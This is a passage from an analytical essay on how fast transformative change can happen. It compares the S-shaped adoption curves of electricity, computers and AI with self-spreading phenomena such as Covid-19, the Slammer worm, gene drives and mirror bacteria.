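Delivery is the most obvious obstacle. The gene editor made for the baby KJ Muldoon had to correct only one mutation, in his liver. An editor for intelligence would have to cross the barrier that keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain, then reach a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Viruses can carry genes into brain cells, but the immune system attacks and remembers them, so a second treatment could be harder to deliver than the first. This is a serious problem for a loop that depends on repeated treatments.

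The risk of harm rises with the number of edits. If each edit had a 1-in-1,000 chance of damaging a cell, one edit would harm 0.1 per cent of the cells it reached, but 500 edits would harm about 39 per cent. The body can't easily replace lost neurons, and doctors can't check the edits outside the body, as they do with blood cells.

Even perfect edits might do little to raise an adult's intelligence. Many of the genes linked to intelligence probably act while the brain is growing, and changing them in a 40-year-old would not rebuild the connections that formed in childhood. The studies behind the scores can't show whether editing adults would work, because they compare people who have carried their variants since conception. Only an experiment on adults could test this, and nobody has shown that editing makes a healthy adult more intelligent.

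If such a treatment worked, the loop might take years instead of decades. Healthy people would normally have to wait about a decade for clinical trials. Volunteers who ignored the rules and built each editor as quickly as Muldoon's doctors built his could perhaps complete a round in a year or two, including the time needed for new discoveries. Even then, the takeoff would be fast at best, not overnight.

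The brain also has physical limits. The essay suggested that a brain could use ten times as much energy now that food is cheap. A reader objected that it would need ten times as much blood, about twice what the heart normally pumps to the entire body, and the author accepted that this might be a problem. Another reader expected the loop to end when a moderately enhanced researcher decided that building an AI from scratch was easier than pushing biology further.

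## Why adoption usually takes decades

Genetically enhanced children would need about twenty years to grow up before they could change anything. Most inventions are useful as soon as someone makes them work, but they too have usually taken decades to spread. Inventors had a practical light bulb in 1879, but twenty years later only about 3 per cent of American homes used electric lighting, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. A technology that people must choose to adopt can transform society overnight only if most of them adopt it within weeks.

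### The S-shaped curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the technology runs out of new users. A common formula for the share of potential users who have adopted by time *t* is:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here *t0* is the date when half of them have adopted, *k* sets the speed, and exp(*x*) means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The formula follows from a simple rule:

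growth in the share per year = k × (share who have adopted) × (share who have not)

Growth is slow at first because few people have the technology and can recommend it, and slow at the end because few remain to persuade. Growth is fastest at the halfway point. While the share is small, it doubles about every 0.69/*k* years, so a product that everyone will eventually use can have the same early figures as one that will stop at a tenth of the market.

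Adoption takes 4.4/*k* years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. If *k* is 0.15, that is about 29 years. For the rise to take two weeks, *k* would have to be about 115.

In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) reviews several later explanations for this pattern. In one, adoption spreads like an epidemic, as people learn about a technology from those who already have it. In another, large firms may gain enough from a new machine to buy it at once, while small ones wait until the price falls. If most firms are medium-sized, a steadily falling price also produces an S-shaped curve. Better information would speed up adoption a great deal if the first explanation were right, but much less if firms were waiting for a lower price.

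### What potential users are waiting for

Cost is the most obvious cause of delay. In the 1990s, a family that wanted to use the internet usually had to buy an expensive computer, and even then the connection was slow and few websites were worth visiting.

Many technologies also need other inventions before they are much use. Cars needed better roads, petrol stations and mechanics. Nobody had much reason to build petrol stations until there were cars, so the two had to spread together. People then have to learn to use the technology, which is hard to do in advance.

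Reorganising an institution takes longer than adopting a new tool, because many people have to change what they do at the same time. An office worker can start using a new program right away, but a company that wants to abolish a department has to move its work, budget and staff. Public bodies can take even longer. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the cost of not replacing it is enormous.

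Law and liability slow adoption most where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital needs to know who will pay if a new machine misses a tumour. Insurers want a record of results before they cover the machine, but someone has to use it to create that record. Medicines face even longer checks in drug trials.

### The electric motor

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of these delays. David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might have said that electric dynamos, which generate electricity, were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". At the time, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories.

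Before electricity, a factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often kept this arrangement, so their factories worked in much the same way as before. In a system called group drive, a motor turned a section of the old shafting, which ran several machines.

The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, so materials moved through the building faster and with less doubling back. Factories could have a single storey and lighter walls, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. Workers could also alter one department without stopping the rest.

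Electricity's share of factory power rose to just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). The S-shaped curve fits these figures well. If it passes through 5 per cent in 1900 and 50 per cent in 1919, *k* is about 0.155, and the curve predicts 82 per cent for 1929.

For about three decades before 1919, productivity in American manufacturing, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used, grew less than 1 per cent a year. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5 per cent a year. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few unusual successes can't explain the change.

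Factory owners had sensible reasons to wait. Their old buildings still worked, and replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, when large power stations began to replace factories' own generators. In the 1920s many firms were building new plants anyway and could design them around unit drive.

Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to save labour just as electric factories made it easier. David and Wright think the two changes reinforced each other, which makes it hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

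*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used this history to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little. It is one case in one country, so we can't infer from it how long other technologies will take. But it shows how a technology can supply half of an industry's power before most of the benefit arrives.

### Adoption lags across countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach different countries, using data on 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. On average, a technology arrived in a country 47 years after its invention, and the median was 35 years. The published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives an average of 45 years.

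Nobody recorded most of these arrival dates, so the economists inferred them. Use of a technology tends to grow very quickly just after it arrives and then more steadily, so if a country's use is still climbing steeply, the technology probably arrived late. The method gave plausible and precise dates for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data.

Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

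| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag, Comin and Hobijn | Average lag, Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 years | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 years | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 years | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 years | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | No estimate | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 14 years |
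| Electric cars | 1973 | No estimate | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 years | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | No estimate | 2 years |

Newer technologies have generally been adopted sooner after their invention. Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years after another had an average lag 4.3 years shorter. They saw this trend throughout the two centuries, so it began long before digital technology. It can't continue in a straight line, because extending it from the 14-year lag for personal computers would give a lag of zero for something invented in about 2006.

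Some of the apparent improvement comes from when the data end. The first study couldn't record a thirty-year lag for a country that still had no internet in 2003. It left that country out of the internet figures, which makes the newest technologies seem to have spread faster than they did. The choice of starting date also affects the measured lag. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although people were driving electric cars before the First World War.

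The two-year figure for 4G is also easy to misread because it is based on the number of people within range of a signal, whether or not they had a phone that could use it. Network companies were upgrading a system they already owned, and their customers already knew what a mobile phone was for.

A technology's arrival is also a poor guide to how much people will use it. Comin and Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (2013) that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get new technologies but falling further behind in how widely they use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that, once a technology has arrived, developing economies use it about 53 per cent as intensively as rich ones, though mobile networks are an exception.

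The historical record therefore partly supports both sides of the argument about AI. Digital technologies can reach most countries within a few years, much faster than steamships or electricity did, but widespread use still takes longer.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI to electricity and the internet. They predict that its effects will be transformative but will take decades.

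The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on distinguishing AI methods, the applications built with them, and adoption. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan further divided adoption into early use and the deeper changes that follow.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Standard tests of ability | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
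| Applications | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much it helps users | The gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

News about AI mostly covers methods. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of test-takers on the American bar exam. But legal practice involves more than answering exam questions, and a model that answers them well may still cite a precedent that doesn't exist. Somebody has to turn the model into a product that a law firm can trust, and then firms have to change how they train, supervise and charge for junior lawyers.

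The later stages also feed back into the earlier ones. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars have taken about twenty years because developers have to test each version on real roads and learn from what goes wrong. If most work is more like driving than chess, AI can't become good at that work until people start using AI to do it.

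Reliability is a particular problem in medicine. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new tools slowly.

Jobs may also survive after AI can do their most visible tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Narayanan points out that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. He suggests this may be because a job is more than the list of tasks in it, not because anyone has found a skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

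In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their theory. It predicts slow effects even if the methods keep improving quickly or AI improves itself, because the obstacles are outside the AI. In a footnote, though, they admit that they might be completely wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement succeeds. That is a large concession, since most people who expect sudden change are predicting self-improvement.

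Slow adoption also wouldn't prove that AI was an ordinary tool. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts many of the points about slow adoption but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong to think AI is controllable without technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that how fast AI is adopted and whether it can be controlled are largely separate questions, and that someone could accept their economic argument but reject their safety argument.

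### Why AI could spread faster

AI software reaches people through devices they already own. Electrification required wires, power stations and eventually new factories, but a company can send a better model to hundreds of millions of phones and computers in a day. This removes much of the delay due to cost and nearly all the delay due to distribution.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but say that sending people a tool is only one of many steps. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. But their example also counts against their argument. When OpenAI improved the product by making ChatGPT choose the model automatically, use rose dramatically within weeks, without people having to learn to choose it themselves.

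One argument that AI could spread faster is that it can help to install itself. With earlier technologies, people had to rearrange their work around the machine. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that a flexible enough AI could adapt to the job instead. It could read a firm's documents, connect its old databases, write the missing software and teach each employee what to do. If it could take over a worker's role unchanged, the firm might benefit without reorganising first.

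This would shorten some steps much more than others. AI might connect a company's systems overnight and draft new contracts for its staff, but people with different interests would still have to agree to those contracts. For now, even AI companies need people to install their products. OpenAI, for example, has sent engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that old firms don't have to change because new ones can replace them. A company that starts with AI managers and AI workers has no departments to abolish or habits to unlearn. *Lab vs. Life* mentions start-ups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. Electrification offers some support for this objection, since the new factories of the 1920s could use unit drive fully while old ones could not.

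Replacement by competition has its own S-shaped curve. Suppose AI-run firms have 1 per cent of an industry's sales, and their sales double every year relative to everyone else's:

years to reach half = log2(99) ≈ 6.6

They would reach 90 per cent after 9.8 years. If their relative sales doubled every three months, they would reach half in 20 months and 90 per cent in about two and a half years. Even at that extraordinary speed, people would have time to see the change coming.

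Such growth is easiest to imagine for work that firms deliver online, such as software or translation. An AI-run airline would still have to buy aircraft, and an AI-run bank would need a licence and customers willing to trust it. Existing companies could also copy the newcomers or ask governments to restrict them. So competition could plausibly overturn some industries within a few years while others change little.

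### Who uses AI now

People have taken up AI much faster than firms have. ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its launch. Narayanan and Kapoor think this figure is misleading because most of those users were just curious, and they note that the total had reached only about 200 million a year later. But early enthusiasm can't explain the faster growth that followed. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, roughly one person in ten worldwide, less than three years after the launch.

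The best figures on American firms come from a survey the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Large firms are more likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the same survey, estimates that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year and that these firms had 32 per cent of all employees.

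Estimates of adoption also depend on who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 per cent figure for firms with a survey of individuals, about 41 per cent of whom said they used generative AI for work. Some of the gap arises because large firms employ so many people. Some workers may also use AI without the knowledge of whoever fills in their company's survey.

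AI adoption figures are also hard to compare over time because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. It had asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and it then began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and accounts (Federal Reserve, 2026). The jump between the two series comes partly from the new wording.

### Nine years to 90 per cent

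At the end of 2025, American firms expected the share using AI to rise from 18 to 22 per cent within six months. Suppose the rise takes eight months, and that adoption then continues along the S-shaped curve. The easiest way to do the calculation is to divide the share of firms that use AI by the share that don't, because on this curve the ratio grows at a constant rate. It starts at 0.18/0.82, or 0.2195, and rises to 0.22/0.78, or 0.2821:

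k = ln(0.2821 / 0.2195) / (8/12 of a year) ≈ 0.376

At 90 per cent, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9:

time from 22 to 90 per cent = ln(9 / 0.2821) / 0.376 ≈ 9.2 years

Half of all firms would be using AI after about 3.4 years. Adoption would be around two and a half times as fast as the electrification of factories, for which *k* was about 0.155, but about 300 times too slow to go from 10 to 90 per cent of firms in two weeks.

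This forecast covers a decade but is based on only two readings, taken eight months apart, so small errors in the survey make a large difference. If the true figures were 18.5 and 21.5 per cent, the rest of the rise would take more than 12 years, but if they were 17.5 and 22.5 per cent, it would take a little over seven.

Other evidence suggests a faster pace. According to Allen, the share of firms using AI grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, under the old survey question. That implies a *k* of at least 0.52, which would take the share from 22 to 90 per cent in less than seven years. The apparent slowdown since then could be real, or it could come from the switch to a wider question, which may have added many casual users at once.

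The formula also assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI. Many American businesses are very small, and some may never see a reason to use it. If the curve levelled off at 60 per cent, adoption would never reach 90 per cent. The formula's dates could just as well be too late, because *k* need not stay constant. Adoption could accelerate when the formula predicts a slowdown if AI became much more capable, or if it were added to the accounting software firms already used without their asking for it.

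### Using AI and reorganising around it

Even if the forecast of 90 per cent proved correct, it would be a poor measure of how much firms had changed. The Census Bureau's count does not distinguish between a florist who asks a chatbot to write an advertisement and an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around AI. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that a technology's spread no longer followed the usual S-shaped curve once they measured how intensively people used it.

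Many people can use AI without using it much. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan cites an estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Use has certainly grown since then, but it is still important to distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it.

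Company earnings show a similar gap. When the consultancy McKinsey surveyed businesses in 2025, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. Only 39 per cent reported any effect on operating profit, and most of those attributed less than 5 per cent of their organisation's operating profit to AI. Profit is an imperfect measure, because competition can force companies to pass the benefits of AI on to customers. But if most of these companies had already reorganised around AI, more of their managers would surely have noticed some effect on earnings, good or bad.

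AI should be furthest ahead in software, since it is good at writing code and programmers adopt new tools readily. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) summarises a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With AI agents that work on their own, developers made 180 per cent more commits (saved changes to code). The number of projects rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of releases (versions that go out to users) by 30 per cent.

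The formula for bottlenecks gives a rough idea of what this means. If AI makes coding 2.8 times faster and releases come out 1.3 times as fast, then coding was about 36 per cent of the work:

p = (1 − 1/1.3) / (1 − 1/2.8) ≈ 0.36

On that assumption, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent. The true limit could be quite different, because commits are a poor measure of work and AI may just make more and smaller ones.

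More software doesn't necessarily mean software gets used more, either. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that Demirer and colleagues also found more new applications in online stores but no matching rise in total use. People have only so much time for new apps. Total use could understate the benefit, though, since a small program that saves one office an hour a week would add little to it.

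Much of the remaining work in software is checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company that gave its several hundred engineers AI tools without spending limits, as part of a drive to double output. The constraint became how much code the engineers could review. Few companies are better placed to introduce AI, so most would probably gain less.

AI could take over the reviewing too, and developers are already trying this. A company that let AI write, check and release its own code would have reorganised much as factories did when they gave up their line shafts, and it might then move much faster than its rivals. But its managers would have to trust the AI to catch mistakes that people now catch, and they would need some experience of the AI's mistakes to know whether that was wise.

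## Epidemics and other changes that spread without being adopted

Some things are self-spreading, which means they multiply and reach people or ecosystems without anyone choosing to use them. A pathogen (a virus or organism that causes disease) copies itself inside the people it infects, and they carry it to others. By contrast, a company has to decide to let AI check its code, and a medicine has to be tested, manufactured and approved before it can help.

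Harm can spread faster than benefit mainly because it can spread without anyone choosing to adopt it. A medicine has to be adopted, and it must also be safe for nearly everyone who takes it, while a pathogen that makes one person in a hundred seriously ill can fill every hospital in a country. Covid-19 became a pandemic in less than three months, and the vaccines took eleven months to reach the public, which was a record speed.

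### From one city to the world

At the end of December 2019, officials in Wuhan told the World Health Organization about 41 cases of unexplained pneumonia. By 16 March 2020, there were more than 170,000 confirmed cases and over 6,500 deaths worldwide. The number of reported cases had doubled about twelve times in eleven weeks, or about once every six days.

The virus spread much faster before people tried to stop it. The first estimates from Wuhan gave a doubling time of six to seven days, but they relied on few cases, and the city was short of tests. In *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020) instead estimated how many people in Wuhan had the virus by combining mobile phone data on travel out of the city with the dates when infected travellers were first found in other provinces. They calculated a doubling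 time of 2.3 to 3.3 days. Estimates from eleven studies in a review, *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, ranged from 2.3 to 7.4 days, so the fastest figures are not certain.

The difference matters to a government deciding when to act. A thousandfold increase takes 60 to 70 days at the first estimates, but only 23 to 33 days at the later ones. Sanche and colleagues estimated that about 4,100 people in Wuhan were infected on 18 January and 18,700 on 23 January, when the city went into lockdown. They projected that without controls the number would reach about 233,000 by the end of the month, with a plausible range of 39,000 to 778,000.

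Epidemics can follow the same S-shaped curve as the adoption of a technology. Infections in Wuhan were growing at a rate of 0.29 a day, or a *k* of about 106 a year, compared with 0.155 for electric power in American factories. At Wuhan's rate, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent would take about 15 days.

The curve assumes that people mix evenly and carry on as normal, but they didn't. In the Chinese case reports, the average time between falling ill and entering hospital fell from 5.5 days before 18 January to 1.5 days afterwards, which gave patients less time to infect others at home or at work. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* found that doubling times lengthened between 20 January and 9 February.

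### Staying at home

Society then changed faster than the virus had spread. By early April 2020, governments had ordered or advised about 3.9 billion people, half of humanity, to stay at home, according to a count by the news agency Agence France-Presse. Almost none of them had been under such orders or advice at the start of the year.

California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March 2020. The tenth state order came on 24 March and the fortieth on 7 April, so most US states acted within three weeks. Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues (2020), in *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders*, counted mandatory orders in 42 states and territories by the end of May. These covered 73 per cent of counties, but not necessarily 73 per cent of people, because county populations vary widely.

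An order doesn't show what people did, but their phones give some idea. *U.S. regional differences in physical distancing* gives the share of people who stayed at home on an average day:

| Region | 1 March 2020 | 1 April 2020 | 31 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 25% | 46% | 35% |
| West | 25% | 43% | 35% |
| Midwest | 25% | 41% | 32% |
| South | 24% | 37% | 30% |

Even in April, most people went out on a given day, because the orders generally allowed shopping, exercise and essential work. By December about half of the increase had disappeared, although cases were no lower.

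Many people also stayed at home before anyone told them to. In Washington, DC, the share of people staying at home rose from 27 to 54 per cent over two weeks in mid-March, before the city's order, according to *Mobile device location data reveal human mobility response to state-level stay-at-home orders*. In most states, movement fell more before the order than after it. Moreland and colleagues found that movement fell in nearly 98 per cent of counties after an order began, but schools were closing and sports leagues were cancelling games at the same time. The orders probably helped, but fear of the virus seems to have caused much of the fall in movement.

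### Working from home

In 2019 Americans worked about 7 per cent of their full paid days at home. The share peaked at around 60 per cent during the pandemic, according to ThinkRemote's *Remote Work Levels Are At The Lowest Since 2020*, which cites a survey of workers. The peak is approximate because the survey began only in May 2020 and used a different question in its first months. The video-call company Zoom reported that its daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to 200 million in March 2020.

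Part of the change lasted. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which reports the survey's latest results, puts the share at about 26 per cent in July 2026. The rise came without any new invention, and Barrero and colleagues equate the lasting part to almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace. By AI Impacts' measure of discontinuities, that is a jump of nearly 40 years.

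| Education | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 31% | 24% | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| 1 to 3 years of college | 39% | 30% | 26% | 24% | 23% |
| Four-year degree | 55% | 40% | 35% | 33% | 31% |
| Graduate degree | 59% | 44% | 36% | 35% | 33% |

These figures may be somewhat high for less educated workers, because people answer the survey online. Most of the fall came in the first year or two, and graduates still do far more of their work at home than other workers. In the year to August 2026, 62 per cent of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 26 per cent split their time and 12 per cent worked entirely at home. So the pandemic transformed working life for most people for a few months, and for a large minority for longer.

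### Car plants in 1942

American car makers changed just as abruptly after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. On 1 January 1942 the government froze car sales. Later that month Donald Nelson, the head of the new War Production Board, banned the production of cars and light trucks after 2 February. The original date was 15 January, but more than 400 dealers complained to a congressional committee, according to *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942).

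Between 1935 and 1941, Americans bought an average of 3.3 million cars a year. In 1943 they bought 139 cars, according to San Jose State University. *The Auto Industry Goes to War* records that car makers did not resume making cars for the public until October 1945.

Stopping took weeks, but starting something new took longer. The Hudson Motor Car Company claimed that one plant was making aircraft parts 29 days after workers moved the car equipment out. A photograph label preserved in Detroit Public Library's *Hudson plant after conversion to war production* repeats the claim, and adds that Hudson had begun work on arms contracts long before car production ended. The historian Christopher Tassava writes that the car companies fully converted only during 1942 and didn't contribute much to aircraft production until 1943. His figures for national output, with 1939 set at 100, show how uneven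 the expansion was:

| Product | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions | 140 | 423 | 2,167 | 3,803 | 2,033 |
| Aircraft | 245 | 630 | 1,706 | 2,842 | 2,805 |
| Steel | 131 | 171 | 190 | 202 | 197 |

Munitions output grew fivefold in 1942, while steel output grew by 11 per cent. Factories could switch to new products much faster than the country could increase steel production.

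In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), the economist Alexander Field calculates that barely 5 per cent of US defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor. He therefore disputes the popular belief that the country was already close to fully mobilised. Mobilisation peaked in November 1943, almost two years after the attack. Field also argues that the sudden change of products made manufacturing less productive. On his figures, productivity fell by 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, after growing by about 3 per cent a year since 1929. Most of what workers learned applied only to particular weapons, which the country soon stopped making.

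### Why people changed so quickly

Americans had known about the war in Europe for more than two years before their car plants converted to war production. In 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using the plants to make aircraft, but company executives rejected the idea, and firms worried about losing customers to competitors who kept making cars. President Roosevelt declared an unlimited national emergency in May 1941, but this helped little. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) describes how one official tried to curb car production that July and another agency challenged his authority. On the day of the Pearl Harbor attack, senior officials agreed that converting the car industry was the "first and biggest item" on their agenda. The attack gave everyone the same obvious reason to act, as the spread of Covid-19 did in March 2020.

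Legal powers also mattered. American states already had the authority to protect public health, so governors could issue orders without waiting for new laws. The wartime government could ban a product and decide who received steel. These powers had limits. A state supreme court struck down one stay-at-home order, and in 1941 officials gave so many projects top priority that they had to create higher grades.

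In both cases, the emergency also made people use tools that had already spread through years of ordinary adoption. Office workers had laptops, broadband and video calls, and Detroit had trained mechanics and huge factories. If the pandemic had arrived in 1990, few offices could have sent their staff home and kept working.

A similar emergency could make people adopt AI very quickly, because it is already on their phones. But most of the fastest changes in 1942 and 2020 involved stopping something, such as car sales or trips to the office, and much of what stopped resumed once the danger passed.

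### The Slammer worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself across a network. Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading early on 25 January 2003 (Greenwich time) through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that it reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

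The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines. Going from one machine to 75,000 requires about 16 doublings, which at 8.5 seconds each would take less than two and a half minutes. Slammer took longer because its copies clogged the networks they used to spread.

Many network operators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour. That eased the congestion but prevented almost no infections, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic.

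Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier. Every owner of a vulnerable machine could have installed it, but many had not, so slow adoption held up the defence but not the attack.

Slammer caused flight cancellations and put cash machines out of service, but it didn't transform society. It carried no instructions to destroy data, restarting a machine removed it, and it affected only one company's database products. Moore and colleagues warned that a worm with a destructive purpose or a more common target would probably have done far more damage. How fast something spreads by itself is therefore a poor guide to its consequences, which depend on what it reaches and what it does there.

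### Gene drives

Animals normally pass each of their gene variants to about half of their offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that nearly all offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't help the animals survive. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. This would protect families without their having to buy anything, a rare case of a benefit that could spread by itself.

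A gene drive can spread only as fast as the animals breed. For an idealised drive that reaches every offspring in a population that mates at random:

share of gene copies without the drive = (starting share)^(2^*n*)

Here *n* is the number of generations. If 1 per cent of copies carry the drive at the start, more than 99 per cent do after nine generations. That would take about nine months in mosquitoes that breed monthly, and more than two years in mice that breed every three months. In humans, at 25 years a generation, it would take 225 years.

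| What spreads | Early doubling time | Time for ten doublings at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm | 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Code Red, an earlier worm | 37 minutes | About 6 hours |
| Covid-19 in Wuhan | 2.3 to 3.3 days | 23 to 33 days |
| Idealised gene drive in mosquitoes | About a month | About 10 months |

In 2018 scientists at Imperial College London reported that a gene drive had eliminated caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations. It would probably take longer in the wild, because mosquitoes have to travel between villages and some may evolve resistance.

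Regulation delays gene drives by years. Nobody is known to have released one into the wild. A government that allowed a release would have to consider its neighbours, since mosquitoes cross borders. Target Malaria, a research project that hopes to use gene drives in Africa, had released only genetically modified mosquitoes without gene drives in Burkina Faso when the government halted its work there in August 2025.

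### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use only one form of each, so their proteins are built from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each, but no such organism exists.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against ever making mirror bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise the bacteria, and that natural predators would not keep their numbers down. They recommended that funders refuse to support attempts to create them. Some of the scientists had spent years working towards the technology, as two of them recalled in Think Global Health.

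The warning came unusually early. By its estimate, mirror bacteria could be possible in 10 to 30 years. Nobody knows how well they would survive outside a laboratory, because they couldn't digest many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria eat. How fast they multiplied in a dish would also be a poor guide to how fast they would cross a continent, since wind, water, animals or people would have to carry them.

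Since then, the debate has mainly been about which research to restrict. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce, and some could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues didn't want to restrict that work. It is harder to decide whether scientists should also avoid some of the intermediate steps towards a mirror cell, which might have uses of their own. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* announced meetings in Manchester and Singapore, among other places, to scrutinise the findings and discuss prevention. After a workshop on biosafety, Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) called for a new understanding between science and society in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"*.

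Mirror bacteria could thus take a very long time to develop and then cause rapid, perhaps irreversible harm, much like the runaway assemblers that worried early writers on nanotechnology. That development time gives governments at least a decade to agree on rules, though they would have to act without a visible threat like the ones that moved people in 1942 and 2020.

### Is engineered biology the likeliest cause?

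Of the three technologies, biotechnology has the best precedent for sudden harm to people's health. Viruses already multiply and spread without anyone manufacturing or buying them, and an engineered virus could in principle do the same. But there are good reasons to doubt that it would reach most of the world within weeks.

Containment can stop an epidemic even without a vaccine. In 2003 SARS infected about 8,000 people in some 30 countries, and health workers stopped it within months by finding patients, isolating them and tracing their contacts. This worked partly because people rarely passed SARS on before they felt ill. It worked much less well against Covid-19, which people often spread without symptoms.

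Immunity also slows an epidemic as more people recover or receive a vaccine. If each infected person would infect *R* others when nobody is immune, the disease stops growing once this share of people is immune:

share needed = 1 − 1/*R*

The early estimate of *R* for Covid-19 was 2.2, which implies that about 55 per cent of people must be immune before the epidemic starts to shrink. Sanche and colleagues estimated 5.7, which raises that share to 82 per cent. Immunity is therefore a weak defence in the first weeks of a new and very contagious disease, when almost nobody is immune.

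Surveillance can help sooner. If an outbreak doubles every three days, finding it nine days earlier means finding it at an eighth of the size. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar pathogens in hospital samples and sewage, but early detection is useful only if officials believe the results and respond.

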